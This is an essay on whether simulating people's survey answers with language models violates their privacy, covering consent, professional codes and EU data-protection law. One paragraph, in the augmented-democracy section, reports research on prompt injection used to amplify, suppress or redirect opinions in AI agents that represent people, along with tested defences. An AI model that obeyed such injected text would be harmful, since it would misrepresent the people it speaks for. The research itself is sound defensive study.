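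Munch argues that such an inference can still violate privacy. He starts from a standard privacy violation, such as using an X-ray device to see into someone's safe, and asks whether the reasons it is wrong also apply to drawing a probable conclusion. One reason is that other people may use what they learn to hurt the person. Someone who wants to harass supporters of abortion rights may well act on an 80% chance, so a good guess can be as dangerous to Joan as a look at her diary. Munch calls the interest at stake "credal privacy", from *credence*, the philosophers' term for a degree of confidence.

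The argument needs evidence that justifies some degree of confidence. A regression fitted to thousands of real answers could provide that evidence, but a language model's 45% for "illegal in most cases" may not, because these models often put a lot of probability on answers that people did not give.

But Munch also argues that an attempt to find something out can be wrong even if it fails, because it risks uncovering information that others could abuse. Munch describes someone who secretly watches a person in the shower but already knows, from permissible occasions, what that person's body looks like. The watcher learns nothing new, yet this still seems to be a violation. Lundgren (2026), in *Inquiry, the Alignment Challenge, the Risk View, and the Right to Privacy*, describes such cases, where someone violates a person's right to privacy without affecting their privacy, as a puzzle for theories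 that define privacy by what others know. If Munch is right about these cases, a firm can't show that it wronged no one just by showing that its simulated answers are worthless.

False guesses are harder to classify. Munch imagines a gay man who is almost certainly straight according to the available evidence. Munch leaves open whether the man loses any privacy when others learn of that evidence. Mainz finds it strange to say that producing false beliefs about people violates their right to privacy.

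Mühlhoff (2021), in *Predictive privacy*, proposes a definition that applies whether or not the prediction is true. An organisation violates a person's *predictive privacy* if it predicts sensitive information about her from many other people's data, against her will or without her knowledge, and the prediction leads to decisions that affect anyone's well-being or freedom. The fault lies in crossing what Mühlhoff calls the *prediction gap*. It is statistically sound to say that 70% of women like Joan favour restrictions, but treating Joan as one of the 70% is a bet on her. The firm makes this bet when it records "illegal in most cases" and discards the 45%.

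Mühlhoff's 2021 definition requires that somebody act on the prediction, but two other versions do not. *Predictive privacy* (Mühlhoff, 2023) requires only that the prediction could result in unequal treatment, and the summary in Mühlhoff's *The Predictive Privacy Project* has no such condition. If the firm files Joan's answer and nobody ever opens the file, the firm violates her predictive privacy under the project's definition and arguably under the 2023 one, but not under the 2021 one.

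A definition that ignores truth puts two different complaints under one name. Joan can object to a correct answer because the firm has found out what she thinks, and to a wrong one because the firm has attributed to her something she doesn't think, which seems closer to defamation than to intrusion. Schneider (2024), in *Analogous Wrongs*, suggests a way to connect these complaints by comparing privacy violations with discrimination. On this account, the wrong lies in holding a belief about someone for an illicit reason. The firm might then wrong Joan by ascribing a view on abortion to her because she is Catholic, whether or not she holds that view. This fits the label-following that Wang and colleagues found in simulated answers.

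### Does refusing make a difference?

Helen Nissenbaum's theory of *contextual integrity* starts from the setting in which information is shared. As Rumbold and Wilson summarise it, whether a flow of information is appropriate depends on the type of information, the roles of the sender, the recipient and the person it concerns, and the terms under which it is shared. A patient can properly share her diagnosis with her doctor, but the doctor can't pass it to her employer.

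In an ordinary survey, a respondent gives a pollster her opinion on the understanding that she may decline. Joan declined, but the firm's file now contains an opinion under her name. The theory fits this case a little awkwardly, because nobody sent the firm her opinion. But the firm does send information if it passes the row to a client, who receives it as Joan's view. The test is whether the flow fits the setting, so a false opinion could fail it just as a true one could.

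Theories that rely on norms or expectations have a weakness here, because a practice might seem to become acceptable simply by spreading. If pollsters routinely simulated everyone who declined, people would come to expect it. Rumbold and Wilson face a version of this problem, because the duty they describe depends on what others can reasonably expect a person to want. They discuss an Orthodox Jewish woman who regards a photograph of herself with her hair down as private, although most people in her English village would never guess that. They conclude that people can't judge what is reasonable from the most common norms alone, and must also consider minorities and anything a person's own conduct reveals about her wishes.

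The firm has reason to think that both Joan and the neighbour it never contacted might want to keep their views on abortion private, but only Joan has turned down a request for them. How much this adds depends on what she refused. If the invitation mentioned abortion, her refusal is fairly good evidence that she did not want the firm to have her view. If it mentioned only "a short survey", she may just have been busy. The evidence is clearest when a panel member skips only the question on abortion.

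The firm also offered Joan a choice and then made sure her choice had no effect on its file. That seems disrespectful even if the guess reveals nothing. Her neighbour has a different complaint, because she never had a chance to object.

### If the simulated answer is right

Suppose Joan supports legal abortion and has kept quiet about it because she could lose friends over her views. A file that lists this view under her name could expose her. She could deny it, and the file wouldn't prove anything, but people might still act on it, as they do on rumours.

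A correct answer also makes Joan easier to target, although an organisation can benefit from guesses that reveal little about any one person. In the earlier invented example, half of all adults and 70% of women with Joan's profile favoured further restrictions. A campaign group that sends 10,000 fundraising letters at random will reach about 5,000 supporters. If it sends them to women with Joan's profile, it will reach about 7,000, even though it can't tell which of these women are supporters.

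Organisations have used predictions in this way. Mühlhoff describes how some American retailers tried to identify pregnant customers from their purchases so they could send them tailored advertising, a practice that became public in 2012. Munch cites the Cambridge Analytica scandal as an example of using personal information to predict voters' political views. Neither case involved simulated survey answers, and predicting a person's views is very different from changing them.

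More worryingly, guesses about people's views could be used to pressure them, for instance by an employer who wants to know which staff support a union or a party. Guesses about votes could weaken the secret ballot, which protects voters because nobody can check how they voted, so nobody can reliably punish or reward them for it. An employer with a good enough model might be able to do that without checking.

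The secret ballot would still give some protection. A model that guesses Jones's vote from his truck will make the same guess however he votes. He can therefore vote as he likes without increasing the risk of punishment, and the employer can't use the model to confirm that he obeyed. But anything the model bases its guess on could become risky, such as the posts he writes, the groups he joins or even the truck, so people might lose some of their freedom outside the voting booth. This is a prediction about how such models could be used, and the risk becomes more serious as the models become more accurate, or as people come to believe that they are.

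### If the simulated answer is wrong

A false answer can bring Joan the same unwanted attention for a view she doesn't hold. It is also hard to rebut, because even saying "that's wrong" reveals part of what she declined to say. If the question had only two possible answers, the denial would reveal hers.

With four answers, a denial still helps the firm. Its model gave the options these probabilities:

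| Answer | Before her denial | After her denial |
|---|---|---|
| Legal in all cases | 10% | 18% |
| Legal in most cases | 27% | 49% |
| Illegal in most cases | 45% | 0% |
| Illegal in all cases | 18% | 33% |

The right-hand column shows the firm's estimates if it believes her and divides the 45% among the other answers in proportion to their probabilities. The estimated chance that she supports legal abortion in all or most cases rises from 37% to 67%. Joan wanted to keep her view private, but correcting the firm's mistake moved its guess to the other side of the debate.

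A false prediction can also come true because people act on it. Bonagiri, Sepúlveda-Arias and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Digital Twins*, imagine a clinic that uses a model of a patient, Diego, to predict his response to different treatments. If it predicts that he will drop out of therapy, his clinicians may become more guarded with him, he may trust them less, and he may drop out as a result. A clinic can also misread a correct prediction. If a model predicts that a patient will miss appointments, the clinic may take this as a sign of low motivation when the real reason is that he has no reliable transport.

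Bonagiri and colleagues worry that institutions will trust such models over the people they represent, so that Diego's disagreement with the model looks like another symptom. Similarly, a firm that trusted its simulated answers might discard a panel member's real answer as careless or dishonest if it contradicted the simulation.

Researchers have measured the errors, which are worst for differences by religion and ethnic origin. A false attribution may be especially unwelcome on these subjects. Damage to a particular person's reputation or treatment is a prediction based on those errors, and Diego is a hypothetical example.

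### A model that can answer the next question too

The firm has produced only one answer so far, but the same persona prompt will work just as well for Joan's views on immigration, her marriage or how she might react to a letter asking for money. Bonagiri and colleagues use the term *shadow twin* for a model of a specific person's mind built without her knowledge or meaningful consent. They also include crude models based on group data, such as "patients like Diego", once somebody treats the output as evidence about Diego himself. By that standard the firm's four-entry version of Joan could qualify. A model built from a panel member's 500 answers would be much closer to a full shadow twin, particularly if the company kept updating it.

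A campaign could try a hundred messages on Joan's shadow twin and send her only the one that worked best, without her knowing about the other 99. An insurer could simulate whether a patient will follow a treatment plan, and a platform could look for when a user is most vulnerable to a message. Bonagiri and colleagues stress that the same ability can be used to help or harm. A therapist could use it to avoid words that would make a patient feel ashamed, and someone else could use it to find those words.

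Bonagiri and colleagues also argue that a less accurate twin is not necessarily less risky, because an inaccurate twin can misrepresent someone and an accurate one can help others manipulate her. At present, misrepresentation looks like the more realistic danger for survey twins, which capture little of what distinguishes one person from another. Bonagiri and colleagues call the term "cognitive digital twin" slightly speculative, though they think the technology is clearly heading that way.

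### What can be said for simulating people anyway

Simulation could help researchers study subjects that people find hard to discuss, and Bonagiri and colleagues accept that it may reduce harm where trial and error on real people would be dangerous. Rumbold and Wilson advised a project that tried to detect seasonal flu from tweets so that health services could respond faster. In their view, such a benefit can justify an inference that infringes someone's right to privacy.

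A firm could add that its guesses are too weak to expose anyone. This is a fair response to the more alarming claims about mind-reading, but with weaker guesses the firm also learns less about Joan and is more likely to record a view she doesn't hold. A firm that says its answers are poor can hardly also argue that they are valuable enough to override her rights, unless their value lies in the totals.

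Researchers are often interested only in the totals, and many publish nothing else. An average over thousands of simulated people reveals almost nothing about Joan. If the firm also deletes the individual answers as soon as it has the average, most of the harms described above can't occur. She could still complain that the firm used her profile after she refused, but that is much less serious than the firm keeping an opinion on file under her name.

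The same point weakens the case for keeping the rows. A firm that justifies an infringement by its benefits should need the infringement to get them. A pollster that only wants to know what the public thinks can ask a model for the totals directly, as Jang and colleagues did, so it has little reason to store a guess beside Joan's name.

### Speaking for people who are absent

The most ambitious argument for simulation is that it could give people more of a say. Elections and consultations leave out many people who lack time to follow every issue, and even voters mostly choose between whole packages of policies. *Augmented democracy*, which Hidalgo introduced in 2018, would give citizens software agents that learn their preferences and help them take part in many more decisions.

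*Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) tests one component of such a system. During Brazil's 2022 presidential election, volunteers saw random pairs of policies and picked the one they preferred in each pair. The 67 policies came from the programmes of the two main candidates, Lula and Bolsonaro. Gudiño-Rosero fine-tuned six language models on some of these choices and had them predict others.

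The models were generally more accurate than assuming that left-wing volunteers always preferred Lula's policies and right-wing volunteers always preferred Bolsonaro's, so they had evidently captured some of the ways people depart from their own side. Using a model to fill in missing preferences in a random sample also gave a better estimate of what all the participants wanted than the sample alone.

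This is a reasonable reply to anyone who compares simulation with perfect participation, since politicians also guess what their voters want, and a party label is a crude guide. But the models learned from preferences the volunteers had supplied, and people who decline to take part supply none. Beating a rule that considers only whether someone is on the left or the right is also a modest achievement for an agent that might speak for that person in a political decision.

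Such agents may also be open to tampering. In another part of the thesis, Gudiño-Rosero used data from a 2023 UK deliberation experiment to study *prompt injection*, in which an attacker writes text that works as an instruction to the model. Attackers can use it to amplify some opinions, suppress others or redirect a consensus. The attacks' success depended on the balance of opinion and on the rhetoric they used. Gudiño-Rosero also tested defences that made the models more resistant.

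Bonagiri and colleagues fear that simulation will replace participation instead of extending it. An institution may prefer simulated people because real ones are slower, cost more and are more likely to resist. It can then claim that a community "would accept" a policy without having asked anyone. Jennifer Stromer-Galley of Syracuse University told Karpas that if political leaders learn what the public thinks from AI and then repeat it back, they help to create a partly artificial public opinion. In the same interview, Claudio Novelli advises parties not to use simulated focus groups to learn how people make sense of politics. He says language models reproduce average behaviour well but are poor at reproducing the outliers who often change other people's minds. The Brazilian experiment can't test these forecasts about institutions because its participants were real volunteers.

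Whether simulating absent people harms them depends much on why they are absent. Someone who has no time to study 67 policies may be glad of an agent that she can inspect, correct and switch off. Someone who refuses to take part may be trying to achieve something by refusing. Imagine that the tenants of a housing block boycott their landlord's survey about a redevelopment because they think he has already made up his mind, and they want him to have no survey to show the council. He knows their ages, incomes and household sizes, so he can defeat the boycott by having a language model produce a response for every flat and reporting to the council that 64% are in favour.

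## Why is consent to being simulated hard to obtain?

The landlord could have asked each tenant for permission to simulate their answers. The tenants in the boycott would have said no, and he would have had nothing to show the council on their behalf. Asking first would settle some of the objections to simulation, but only for people whom a pollster can reach and who understand what they are agreeing to.

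The International Chamber of Commerce and ESOMAR, a research association, publish the market research industry's main international code. The *International Code on Market, Opinion and Social Research and Data Analytics* (2025) defines consent as a "freely given, specific and informed indication of agreement". Consent to being simulated is hard to make specific or informed, because a model that can answer one survey as a particular person can also answer any other survey as that person.

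### People who have already answered

The people whose records are used in these simulations agreed to take a survey. Wang and colleagues, who gave such records to 14 language models, acknowledge that the respondents' consent "did not anticipate" this use. They had no contact with the respondents, so instead of asking for consent, they limited who could see the records. They processed the restricted data, which came from a survey on national identity, only on their own machines, and sent commercial models only the Pew data, which were already public. They also did not release the individual prompts and predictions from the restricted survey.

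Similarly, Pew Research Center never exposes respondents' identifying information to open, public AI tools, according to Deane. Such precautions protect people's records, but they can't establish whether those people would have agreed to be simulated.

Researchers can make a good case for using old answers to estimate what a population thinks without new consent, because respondents never approve each analysis of their answers. People who took the General Social Survey in 1972 did not approve the statistical methods of later decades, and statisticians have long filled in skipped questions without asking anyone. The case is weaker when a model answers new questions as one respondent and the researcher files the results under her ID number, because the file then contains opinions she never expressed.

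Bonagiri and colleagues distinguish consent to data processing from consent to being modelled or simulated. Their hypothetical patient, Diego, might let a clinic use his records for treatment without realising that the clinic will test possible conversations on a model of him. Someone who answers a survey has even less reason to expect that a model trained on her answers will be used to answer for strangers.

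Panel members are easier to ask for consent because the company that runs the panel is still in touch with them. Peng and colleagues invited the people their twins simulate back for new studies, and could have asked for new permissions at the same time. The records used to build the twins are public and have been downloaded about 15,000 times, so anyone can put new questions to the twins. But only the original team can ask the participants for permission, because it protects their privacy by withholding the identifiers that others would need to contact them.

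A panel company that can reach its members still has to tell them what they would be agreeing to. In *Big Data's End Run Around Procedural Privacy Protections*, Barocas and Nissenbaum (2014) argue that companies can't give proper notice in advance, because much of the value of data lies in uses that nobody has thought of yet. A panel member who agrees to be simulated today can't know whether a client will ask the simulation next year about her marriage, or about a war that hasn't started.

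The company could ask her permission before simulating her answer to each new question, but asking her the question itself would take about as much of her time and produce a real answer. Permission to simulate her answer to any question would preserve the savings, but it would hardly be specific. Permission by topic is a reasonable compromise, although answers on one topic can reveal views on another, as Kim and Lee's results on same-sex marriage showed.

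Longer explanations don't necessarily help. Barocas and Nissenbaum describe a "transparency paradox", in which a notice simple enough to understand leaves out important details, while one with all the details confuses even sophisticated readers.

### What did Joan say no to?

Suppose Joan declined to take a firm's survey, and the firm doesn't know what she objected to. She may dislike hearing from strangers, in which case simulation suits her because the firm need never contact her again. She may have been busy, and simulation takes none of her time. Or she may not want the firm to know what she thinks about abortion, in which case simulating her answers is an attempt to get the information she refused to give.

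The firm clearly benefits from assuming that she declined because she was busy. Even if she did, that shows only that simulating her answers wouldn't defeat the purpose of her refusal, not that she agreed to it.

Suppose 100 women decline a survey firm's call, 60 because they are busy, 25 because they dislike such calls and 15 because they want to keep their views private. The firm can't tell who had which reason, so if it simulates all 100, it overrides the wishes of the 15 who wanted privacy. If it simulates none of them, it loses only 100 unreliable guesses and can still estimate public opinion by weighting the answers it has. The firm therefore loses very little by assuming that anyone who refuses without giving a reason doesn't want her views inferred.

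Finding out why people declined would mean contacting some who may have refused because they don't want to be contacted. The firm could instead add a box to the original invitation: "If you would rather not take part, may we estimate your answers from information we hold?" This would help with people who read the invitation and reply, but most people who lose contact with the firm do neither, and their silence doesn't indicate agreement.

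A skipped question is easier to interpret than a refusal to take the whole survey. If a panel member answers 60 questions but skips the one on abortion, the reason isn't that she objected to being contacted or lacked time. She may want to keep her view private, have no opinion, or find that none of the options fit. If she has no opinion, any simulated answer that gives her one is wrong, no matter how much information about her the model uses.

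### People nobody has asked

People who were never contacted have had no chance to refuse being simulated. To ask them, a firm needs their names and contact details, so it has to collect data about them before it can request their consent. Asking everyone is also impractical for a project that covers millions of adults.

This excuse is weaker for the operators with the most reason to ask for consent, because they can mostly contact the people they simulate. A company that takes the neighbour's profile from its customer database and saves a simulated answer beside her name can usually send her a letter. A researcher who invents a 58-year-old Catholic woman for a silicon sample has nobody to write to, but also hasn't attached an answer to a real person.

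An alternative is to simulate people unless they object, and to keep a list of those who do. A do-not-call list can contain only phone numbers, because callers have to use the number, but a do-not-simulate list would need enough information to recognise a person in a voter file, a customer database or a survey panel, such as her name, address and date of birth. This would create a new record about people who want fewer records about themselves. If the list let people object by topic, an entry under "abortion" could suggest that someone had a view on it that they wanted to hide.

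Every company that simulates people would also need access to the list, or Joan would have to object to each one separately, including those she has never heard of. Replacing the names with scrambled codes would not hide who had objected if all the companies had to use the same scrambling method to find matches. Anyone with a voter file could scramble every name on it and see which codes were on the list.

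An opt-out list wouldn't work well for unnamed profiles, because the operator would have to identify "a widowed 58-year-old vet in this county" to check whether she had opted out.

### How a few people's consent exposes everyone else

Even if the firm respects every objection and uses only the answers of women who gladly agreed, it can still guess what Joan thinks, because those women have told it what women like her tend to think. Barocas and Nissenbaum call this the "tyranny of the minority", in which a few people's choice to disclose something about themselves exposes everyone who shares their more visible traits.

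One example is the American retailer Target. A small share of its customers had signed up for its baby shower registry, so Target knew that they were expecting. Its analysts looked for distinctive patterns in what these women bought, then searched for the same patterns in the records of customers who had told Target nothing about a pregnancy.

The minority can be very small. Suppose that 70% of women with Joan's profile favour further restrictions on abortion, and that the firm interviews a random 25 of them. There is about a 98% chance that most of the 25 favour restrictions, so the firm will almost certainly learn which answer to guess for everybody else, no matter how many women fit the profile.

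Withdrawing one person's answer has little effect on a pattern estimated from many people. If 700 of 1,000 consenting women favour restrictions and one of the 700 withdraws her answer, the estimate falls from 70% to 69.97%. Barocas and Nissenbaum conclude that a person's refusal matters less as the people who consent become more representative of the population.

People who answer surveys are often not representative, so patterns in their answers may not hold for people who decline. This would make a firm's guesses about decliners less accurate, but the firm could still make them.

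Joan's consent still matters. She can't stop the firm from learning the pattern, and it would be unreasonable to let every rural Catholic woman veto what the others say about themselves. But the firm has to choose whether to apply the pattern to her and save the result. It could ask her about that step and honour her answer, even though nothing technical forces it to. Withholding data is a poor defence because of the tyranny of the minority, but that doesn't entitle a company to ignore someone who objects.

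*Real Risks of Fake Data* (2024), a paper on artificial training data, draws on the legal scholar Salome Viljoen's idea that data create a "vertical" relation between a person and whoever collects her data, and "horizontal" relations between her and others who share her features. A consent form covers only the vertical relation. The paper suggests that communities could help create the artificial data that represent them, which would give people who share those features some say. That might work for a group with its own institutions, but rural Catholic women in their fifties have no body that could consent for them, and they disagree among themselves about abortion.

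The paper's main warning about consent is that artificial data can let companies bypass it. The US Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, has often brought cases against companies for collecting data without proper consent. In several settlements, it has made companies delete both the data and the models trained on it. If a company trains on artificial data instead, it is much harder to determine whose consent was missing or which models were built from whose records.

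An example from facial recognition is Microsoft's FaceSynthetics dataset, which contains 100,000 artificial faces, all derived from scans of 511 real people. These faces don't belong to actual people who could be asked for permission.

Suppose a firm simulates the answers of its survey panel and sells a million of them without the respondent numbers, and the buyer trains a new model on these answers. A panel member who later withdraws can have her own record deleted, but the buyer can't tell which of the million answers simulate hers.

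*Real Risks of Fake Data* also observes that there would be no gap for artificial data to fill if people had been represented, or able to consent, in the first place. The paper is about faces missing from image collections, but the point applies rather well to people who decline surveys, since a pollster has no need to simulate those who agreed and answered.

### What research ethics rules and professional codes require

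In the United States, the Common Rule governs research on people that federal agencies fund or carry out, and many universities apply it more widely. Its definition of a human subject (section 46.102 of Title 45 of the federal regulations) includes any living person about whom a researcher obtains, uses, studies, analyses or generates identifiable private information, even if the researcher never speaks to them.

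The word "generate" seems to describe what happened to Joan, but her simulated answer may not be private information as the rule defines it. The rule gives two main examples: behaviour that a person reasonably expects nobody to observe or record, and information that she provided for a specific purpose and expects to stay private. A guess about Joan's opinion fits neither example. A panel member has a clearer case, because a university that puts her identifiable earlier answers into a prompt is using private information about her, whatever the model replies.

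Even then, the researchers may not need her consent. The rule exempts much research on existing data, for example if the data are publicly available, or if the researchers record them so that nobody can readily identify the people and agree not to contact or re-identify them. Research on a public set of twins will often be exempt. An ethics board can also waive consent for a low-risk study that would be impracticable if consent were required. If the study uses identifiable information, the researchers must also show that the work would be impracticable without that information, which would be difficult for a pollster that wants only totals.

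Joan's firm is probably outside the Common Rule, since it is private and receives no federal money. Bonagiri and colleagues point out that many simulations won't count as research anyway. An employer that simulates which staff might resign would call it management, and a platform that simulates its users' reactions would call it product design. Bonagiri and colleagues want independent review of high-risk simulations whether or not anyone calls them research.

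Commercial pollsters answer mainly to professional codes. Over 60 associations in more than 50 countries recognise the ICC/ESOMAR code, and several of its articles bear on simulation:

- People whom a researcher approaches "to participate as data subjects" may decline. The code counts anyone whose data a researcher uses as a data subject, so Joan could argue that she refused any use of her data, including in a persona prompt.
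- Researchers who reuse existing personal data must check that the new use fits the original purpose and that nobody specifically excluded it at the time. Few people who took older surveys would have thought to exclude a digital twin. Researchers must also honour a person's request not to reuse her data, but she has to know about the reuse to make one.
- Researchers need separate consent to use someone's data for anything other than research, which includes trying to change her opinions. A campaign that sends Joan a letter based on her simulated answer would need this consent.
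- Researchers must tell clients when they use synthetic personas. When they publish findings, they must disclose any significant role that synthetic data played.

No article of the code specifically requires researchers to tell a person that they have built a persona of her, though they must warn people who are about to be interviewed by a synthetic persona. Joan's best protection is therefore the general right to decline, but the firm could answer that it respected her refusal because it never interviewed her.

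The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR) has addressed simulation more directly. Its *Code of Ethics* (2026) defines participants and respondents as human beings, and sets apart responses generated, inferred or modeled with AI, including digital twins. A March draft, *Proposed Code for member review* (2026), also proposed that researchers label such cases and not call the data a "poll" or "survey". The *Summary of changes for membership vote* (2026) adds proposals that researchers report how many human responses an estimate is based on and explain how they created any artificial sample.

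These rules help people who read polls, who would otherwise mistake a simulation for a survey. They do less for the person simulated. The client can see from a label on Joan's row that she didn't give the answer, but the row still contains it. The definition could even work against her, because a firm might conclude that if a digital twin isn't a participant, it is owed none of the duties owed to participants, and forget that the twin represents a real person.

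### Could the firm ask the twin?

If a twin can predict a person's answers, a firm could in theory ask the twin whether that person would mind being simulated. A test by Peng and colleagues shows what might happen, although it was about online advertising.

About 1,200 people each read a description of one advertising practice and rated how much it violated their privacy, on a scale starting at 1 ("not at all"). Each person's twin then rated the same practice.

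| Advertising practice | Average human rating | Average twin rating | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ads, no tracking | 1.74 | 1.00 | – |
| Untargeted ads, no tracking | 2.13 | 1.00 | – |
| Ads chosen to suit the page | 2.66 | 1.00 | – |
| Ads for a group, with browsing data kept on the user's device | 4.67 | 2.71 | 0.01 |
| Ads for the individual, with browsing data kept on the user's device | 4.46 | 2.82 | −0.07 |
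| Ads for the individual, based on tracking across websites | 5.47 | 4.60 | 0.09 |

The twins rated every practice as less invasive than the people did. For the first three practices, every twin answered "not at all", so a correlation with the people's ratings can't be calculated. For the other three, the correlations were close to zero, so a twin's rating was almost no help in predicting how its own human felt.

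The twins ranked the six practices in roughly the right order, with a rank correlation of 0.88 between the two sets of averages, so the model can roughly predict which practices people in general find more intrusive. But consent depends on what each person accepts, which the twins could not usefully predict. A firm that used them to decide whom it may simulate would do about as well choosing people at random. If twins understate objections to simulation as they do objections to advertising, the firm would also infer consent too often.

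The human pattern seems to be robust. *Understanding Consumers' Perceived Privacy Violations in Online Advertising* (2024) reports four experiments with 6,938 people in the United States and the European Union. Ratings there also rose with the amount of tracking and targeting, and in people's written explanations, a sense of being under surveillance was most strongly associated with their ratings. The implications for simulation are unclear. Joan might feel less watched by a firm that guesses her view from four facts than by one that follows her across the internet, or she might find the guess creepier. To find out, researchers would have to ask people rather than their twins.

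Even an accurate prediction that someone would agree isn't agreement, so a better model wouldn't solve the problem. A man who borrows his neighbour's car because he is sure she wouldn't mind has still taken it without asking, even if he is right. The ICC/ESOMAR code is consistent with this view, since it requires an individual's agreement and defines an individual as a human being, as distinct from a synthetic persona. The firm would also have to simulate Joan in order to ask her twin, so it would already have done what it was seeking permission to do.

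### Separate permissions for each step

Bonagiri and colleagues propose *layered consent*, in which a person gives or refuses permission for each use of her data separately. They want to prevent what they call "consent laundering", where agreement to one thing becomes cover for another. The idea builds on *dynamic consent* in medical research, where participants can review and change their choices online as a project develops. Their full list includes letting a model act on a person's behalf, which surveys rarely involve. A survey panel could start with four permissions:

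| Permission | What the panel member allows | What it can't settle |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | The company records her answers and profile | Whether anyone may build a model from them |
| Modelling | The company uses her record to build or tune a model | What the model then reveals about people like her |
| Simulation | The company generates answers in her place, perhaps only on certain topics | Questions that nobody has thought of yet |
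| Reuse | The company sells the answers or uses them for a new purpose | What buyers do with their copies if she changes her mind |

Asking for separate consent to each use is a clear improvement on a single tick box. A panel member could let the company use her answers to improve its estimates but forbid it to simulate her, and many people might well choose that. A company that wanted to sell a simulation of her to an insurer would have to ask her first.

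If a respondent can decide about simulation and reuse separately for each of ten topics, she has 22 decisions to make, counting the other two permissions, and she will probably tick most of the boxes without much thought. She may also feel she has to agree. If a paid panel drops members who refuse to have a digital twin, their consent isn't entirely free. Bonagiri and colleagues want people to be able to refuse without losing access to work, education, care or public services, and panel membership might need a similar protection.

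Consent to being simulated is hard to withdraw. Under the ICC/ESOMAR code, people can withdraw from research at any time, but researchers have to delete their data only if this is feasible and doesn't compromise earlier results. Even if a company deletes everything except a person's name and basic profile, it can still simulate her from other people's answers, as it could with someone who never took part. Her withdrawal therefore has little effect unless it covers simulation from any source.

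Layered consent protects Joan and her neighbour only if the firm treats a missing permission as a refusal. The firm then couldn't attach a simulated answer to either of them, and it wouldn't need an opt-out list. If it treated a missing permission as consent, it could simulate both, and only panel members who had agreed to take part would have any real control.

Medical research relies on more than the patient's consent. Barocas and Nissenbaum point out that other experts judge whether a study is worth its risks before a patient sees the consent form, so she knows there are limits to what anyone may ask of her. A similar review could protect Joan without anyone having to contact her, because the reviewers could ask why the firm needs an answer under her name.

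## Does data-protection law cover simulated answers?

In the European Union, a regulator can require the firm to justify keeping an answer under Joan's name, and can fine it or order it to delete the answer. The EU's main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), applies to organisations established in the EU, and to organisations outside it that offer goods or services to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour there. It doesn't normally cover an American firm that simulates an American, so suppose for now that Joan lives in rural Ireland and the firm is in Dublin.

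The Court of Justice of the EU has yet to rule on a survey answer from a language model, but one of its cases involved a similar kind of estimate. From 2017, Austria's postal company used an algorithm to estimate people's affinity with political parties from social and demographic traits, and sold the results for targeted advertising. It recorded one man as having a high affinity with a certain party. The company had not shared this with anyone, but he was offended by the label and upset that the company kept it, so he sued for €1,000. His case, *UI v Österreichische Post* (C-300/21, 2023), reached the Court of Justice on the question of damages. The Austrian courts treated the estimate as personal data about his political opinions, although it was a statistical guess.

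### Is a guess about Joan her personal data?

The GDPR defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. In the leading case on "relating to", Peter Nowak, a trainee accountant in Ireland, failed an exam and asked to see his answers and the examiner's comments. The examining body refused because it did not regard them as personal data, according to Thomas Helbing's *CJEU, Judgment of 20 December 2017, C-434/16, Nowak*.

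In *Peter Nowak v Data Protection Commissioner* (2017), the Court of Justice of the EU ruled that a candidate's written exam answers and the examiner's comments on them were the candidate's personal data. The court explained that personal data can include opinions and assessments, provided that their content, purpose or effect links them to a particular person.

The model's guess is more like the examiner's comments than the candidate's answers, because the person it describes did not produce it. The Court's reasoning about the comments, which SCL reproduces in *Exam Answers and Examiner's Comments are Personal Data*, applies fairly well to the guess. The comments assessed the candidate, were written to record that assessment, and could affect him. Joan's row describes her view, the firm created it to record an estimate of that view, and a client might treat her differently because of it.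 Any one of these links would be enough under the test that EU regulators had been using before *Nowak*, which Korff (2014), a professor of international law, sets out.

A simulated answer can be personal data even if it is wrong. Under the regulators' 2007 opinion on personal data, information, such as "Titius is a good worker and merits promotion" (quoted in BDK Advokati's *Nowak*), need not be true or proven to count. If false information fell outside the law, nobody could use the law to correct it.

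The firm might instead rely on an earlier case, from 2014, in which the Court held that the legal analysis in an immigration file was not the applicant's personal data, as Mondaq's *Court of Justice rules on the definition of personal data* reports. But a legal analysis applies rules to facts about a person, whereas Joan's row contains what looks like a fact about her. The case might apply better to the invented reasoning that some persona prompts call for, though that reasoning is also presented as her thinking.

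A lawyer acting for Joan would do better to rely on *Nowak*, under which the firm's assessment of her is enough, than on *EDPS v SRB* (2025). In *SRB*, the Court of Justice of the EU held that a personal opinion is necessarily linked to the person whose thinking it expresses. An opinion is therefore personal data if its author is identifiable, without any analysis of content, purpose or effect, according to Jones Day's *CJEU clarifies scope of personal data in EDPS v SRB decision* (2025). But as EM Law (2025) describes the ruling, it concerns comments that express someone's own views, and the answer in Joan's row does not express her thinking.

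### Who can tell that the row is about her?

*EDPS v SRB* also dealt with identification. After the Spanish bank Banco Popular failed, the Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU agency that handles failing banks, asked former shareholders and creditors for comments. It sent some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte with codes in place of names. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees privacy in EU institutions, objected that the SRB had not told the people who commented. The Court held that coded data can be personal for the organisation with the key but not for a recipient with no realistic way of identifying anyone. Chiara (2025) calls this a "relative approach" in *The Court of Justice Upholds a Relative Approach to EU Data Protection*. The case arose under the data-protection law for EU institutions, but the Court said that this law uses the same concepts as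 the GDPR.

In Joan's case, the same answer could be personal data in one set of hands and not in another:

| Holder | What it holds | Personal data for that holder? |
|---|---|---|
| The polling firm | The contact list, her respondent number and the simulated answer | Yes |
| The company that runs the model | A detailed profile with no name | Depends on how easily it could match the profile to her |
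| A client | A broad profile and the answer, with no respondent number | Probably not, if thousands of people fit |
| A newspaper reader | The total for all respondents | No |

Mondaq's *The art of staying anonymous* explains that the test considers the cost and time of identifying someone and the available technology, including its likely development. The status of the data in the middle rows of the table can therefore change. An AI agent that can re-identify someone for less than 50 cents lets more recipients do so, and data that was anonymous when a client bought it may not stay anonymous.

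The firm must still tell Joan who receives her data, even if it removes her name before sending the prompt. Clifford Chance's *Pseudonymized data after EDPS v SRB* (2025) notes that the Court judges this duty from the viewpoint of the organisation that collects the data, at the time of collection.

A trained model can also contain personal data. Under Opinion 28/2024 of the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators, a model is anonymous only if the chance of extracting the personal data it was trained on, deliberately or by accident, is insignificant. A model designed to provide information about the people in its training data is not anonymous. Kim and Lee's list of 50 numbers for each survey participant would probably be personal data for anyone who could match the lists to people. Guidance on synthetic data, such as that of the UK's Information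 Commissioner's Office, similarly covers whether anyone can recognise a real person in an artificial record. It covers in less detail artificial answers that somebody deliberately files under a real person's number.

### Does it reveal something especially sensitive?

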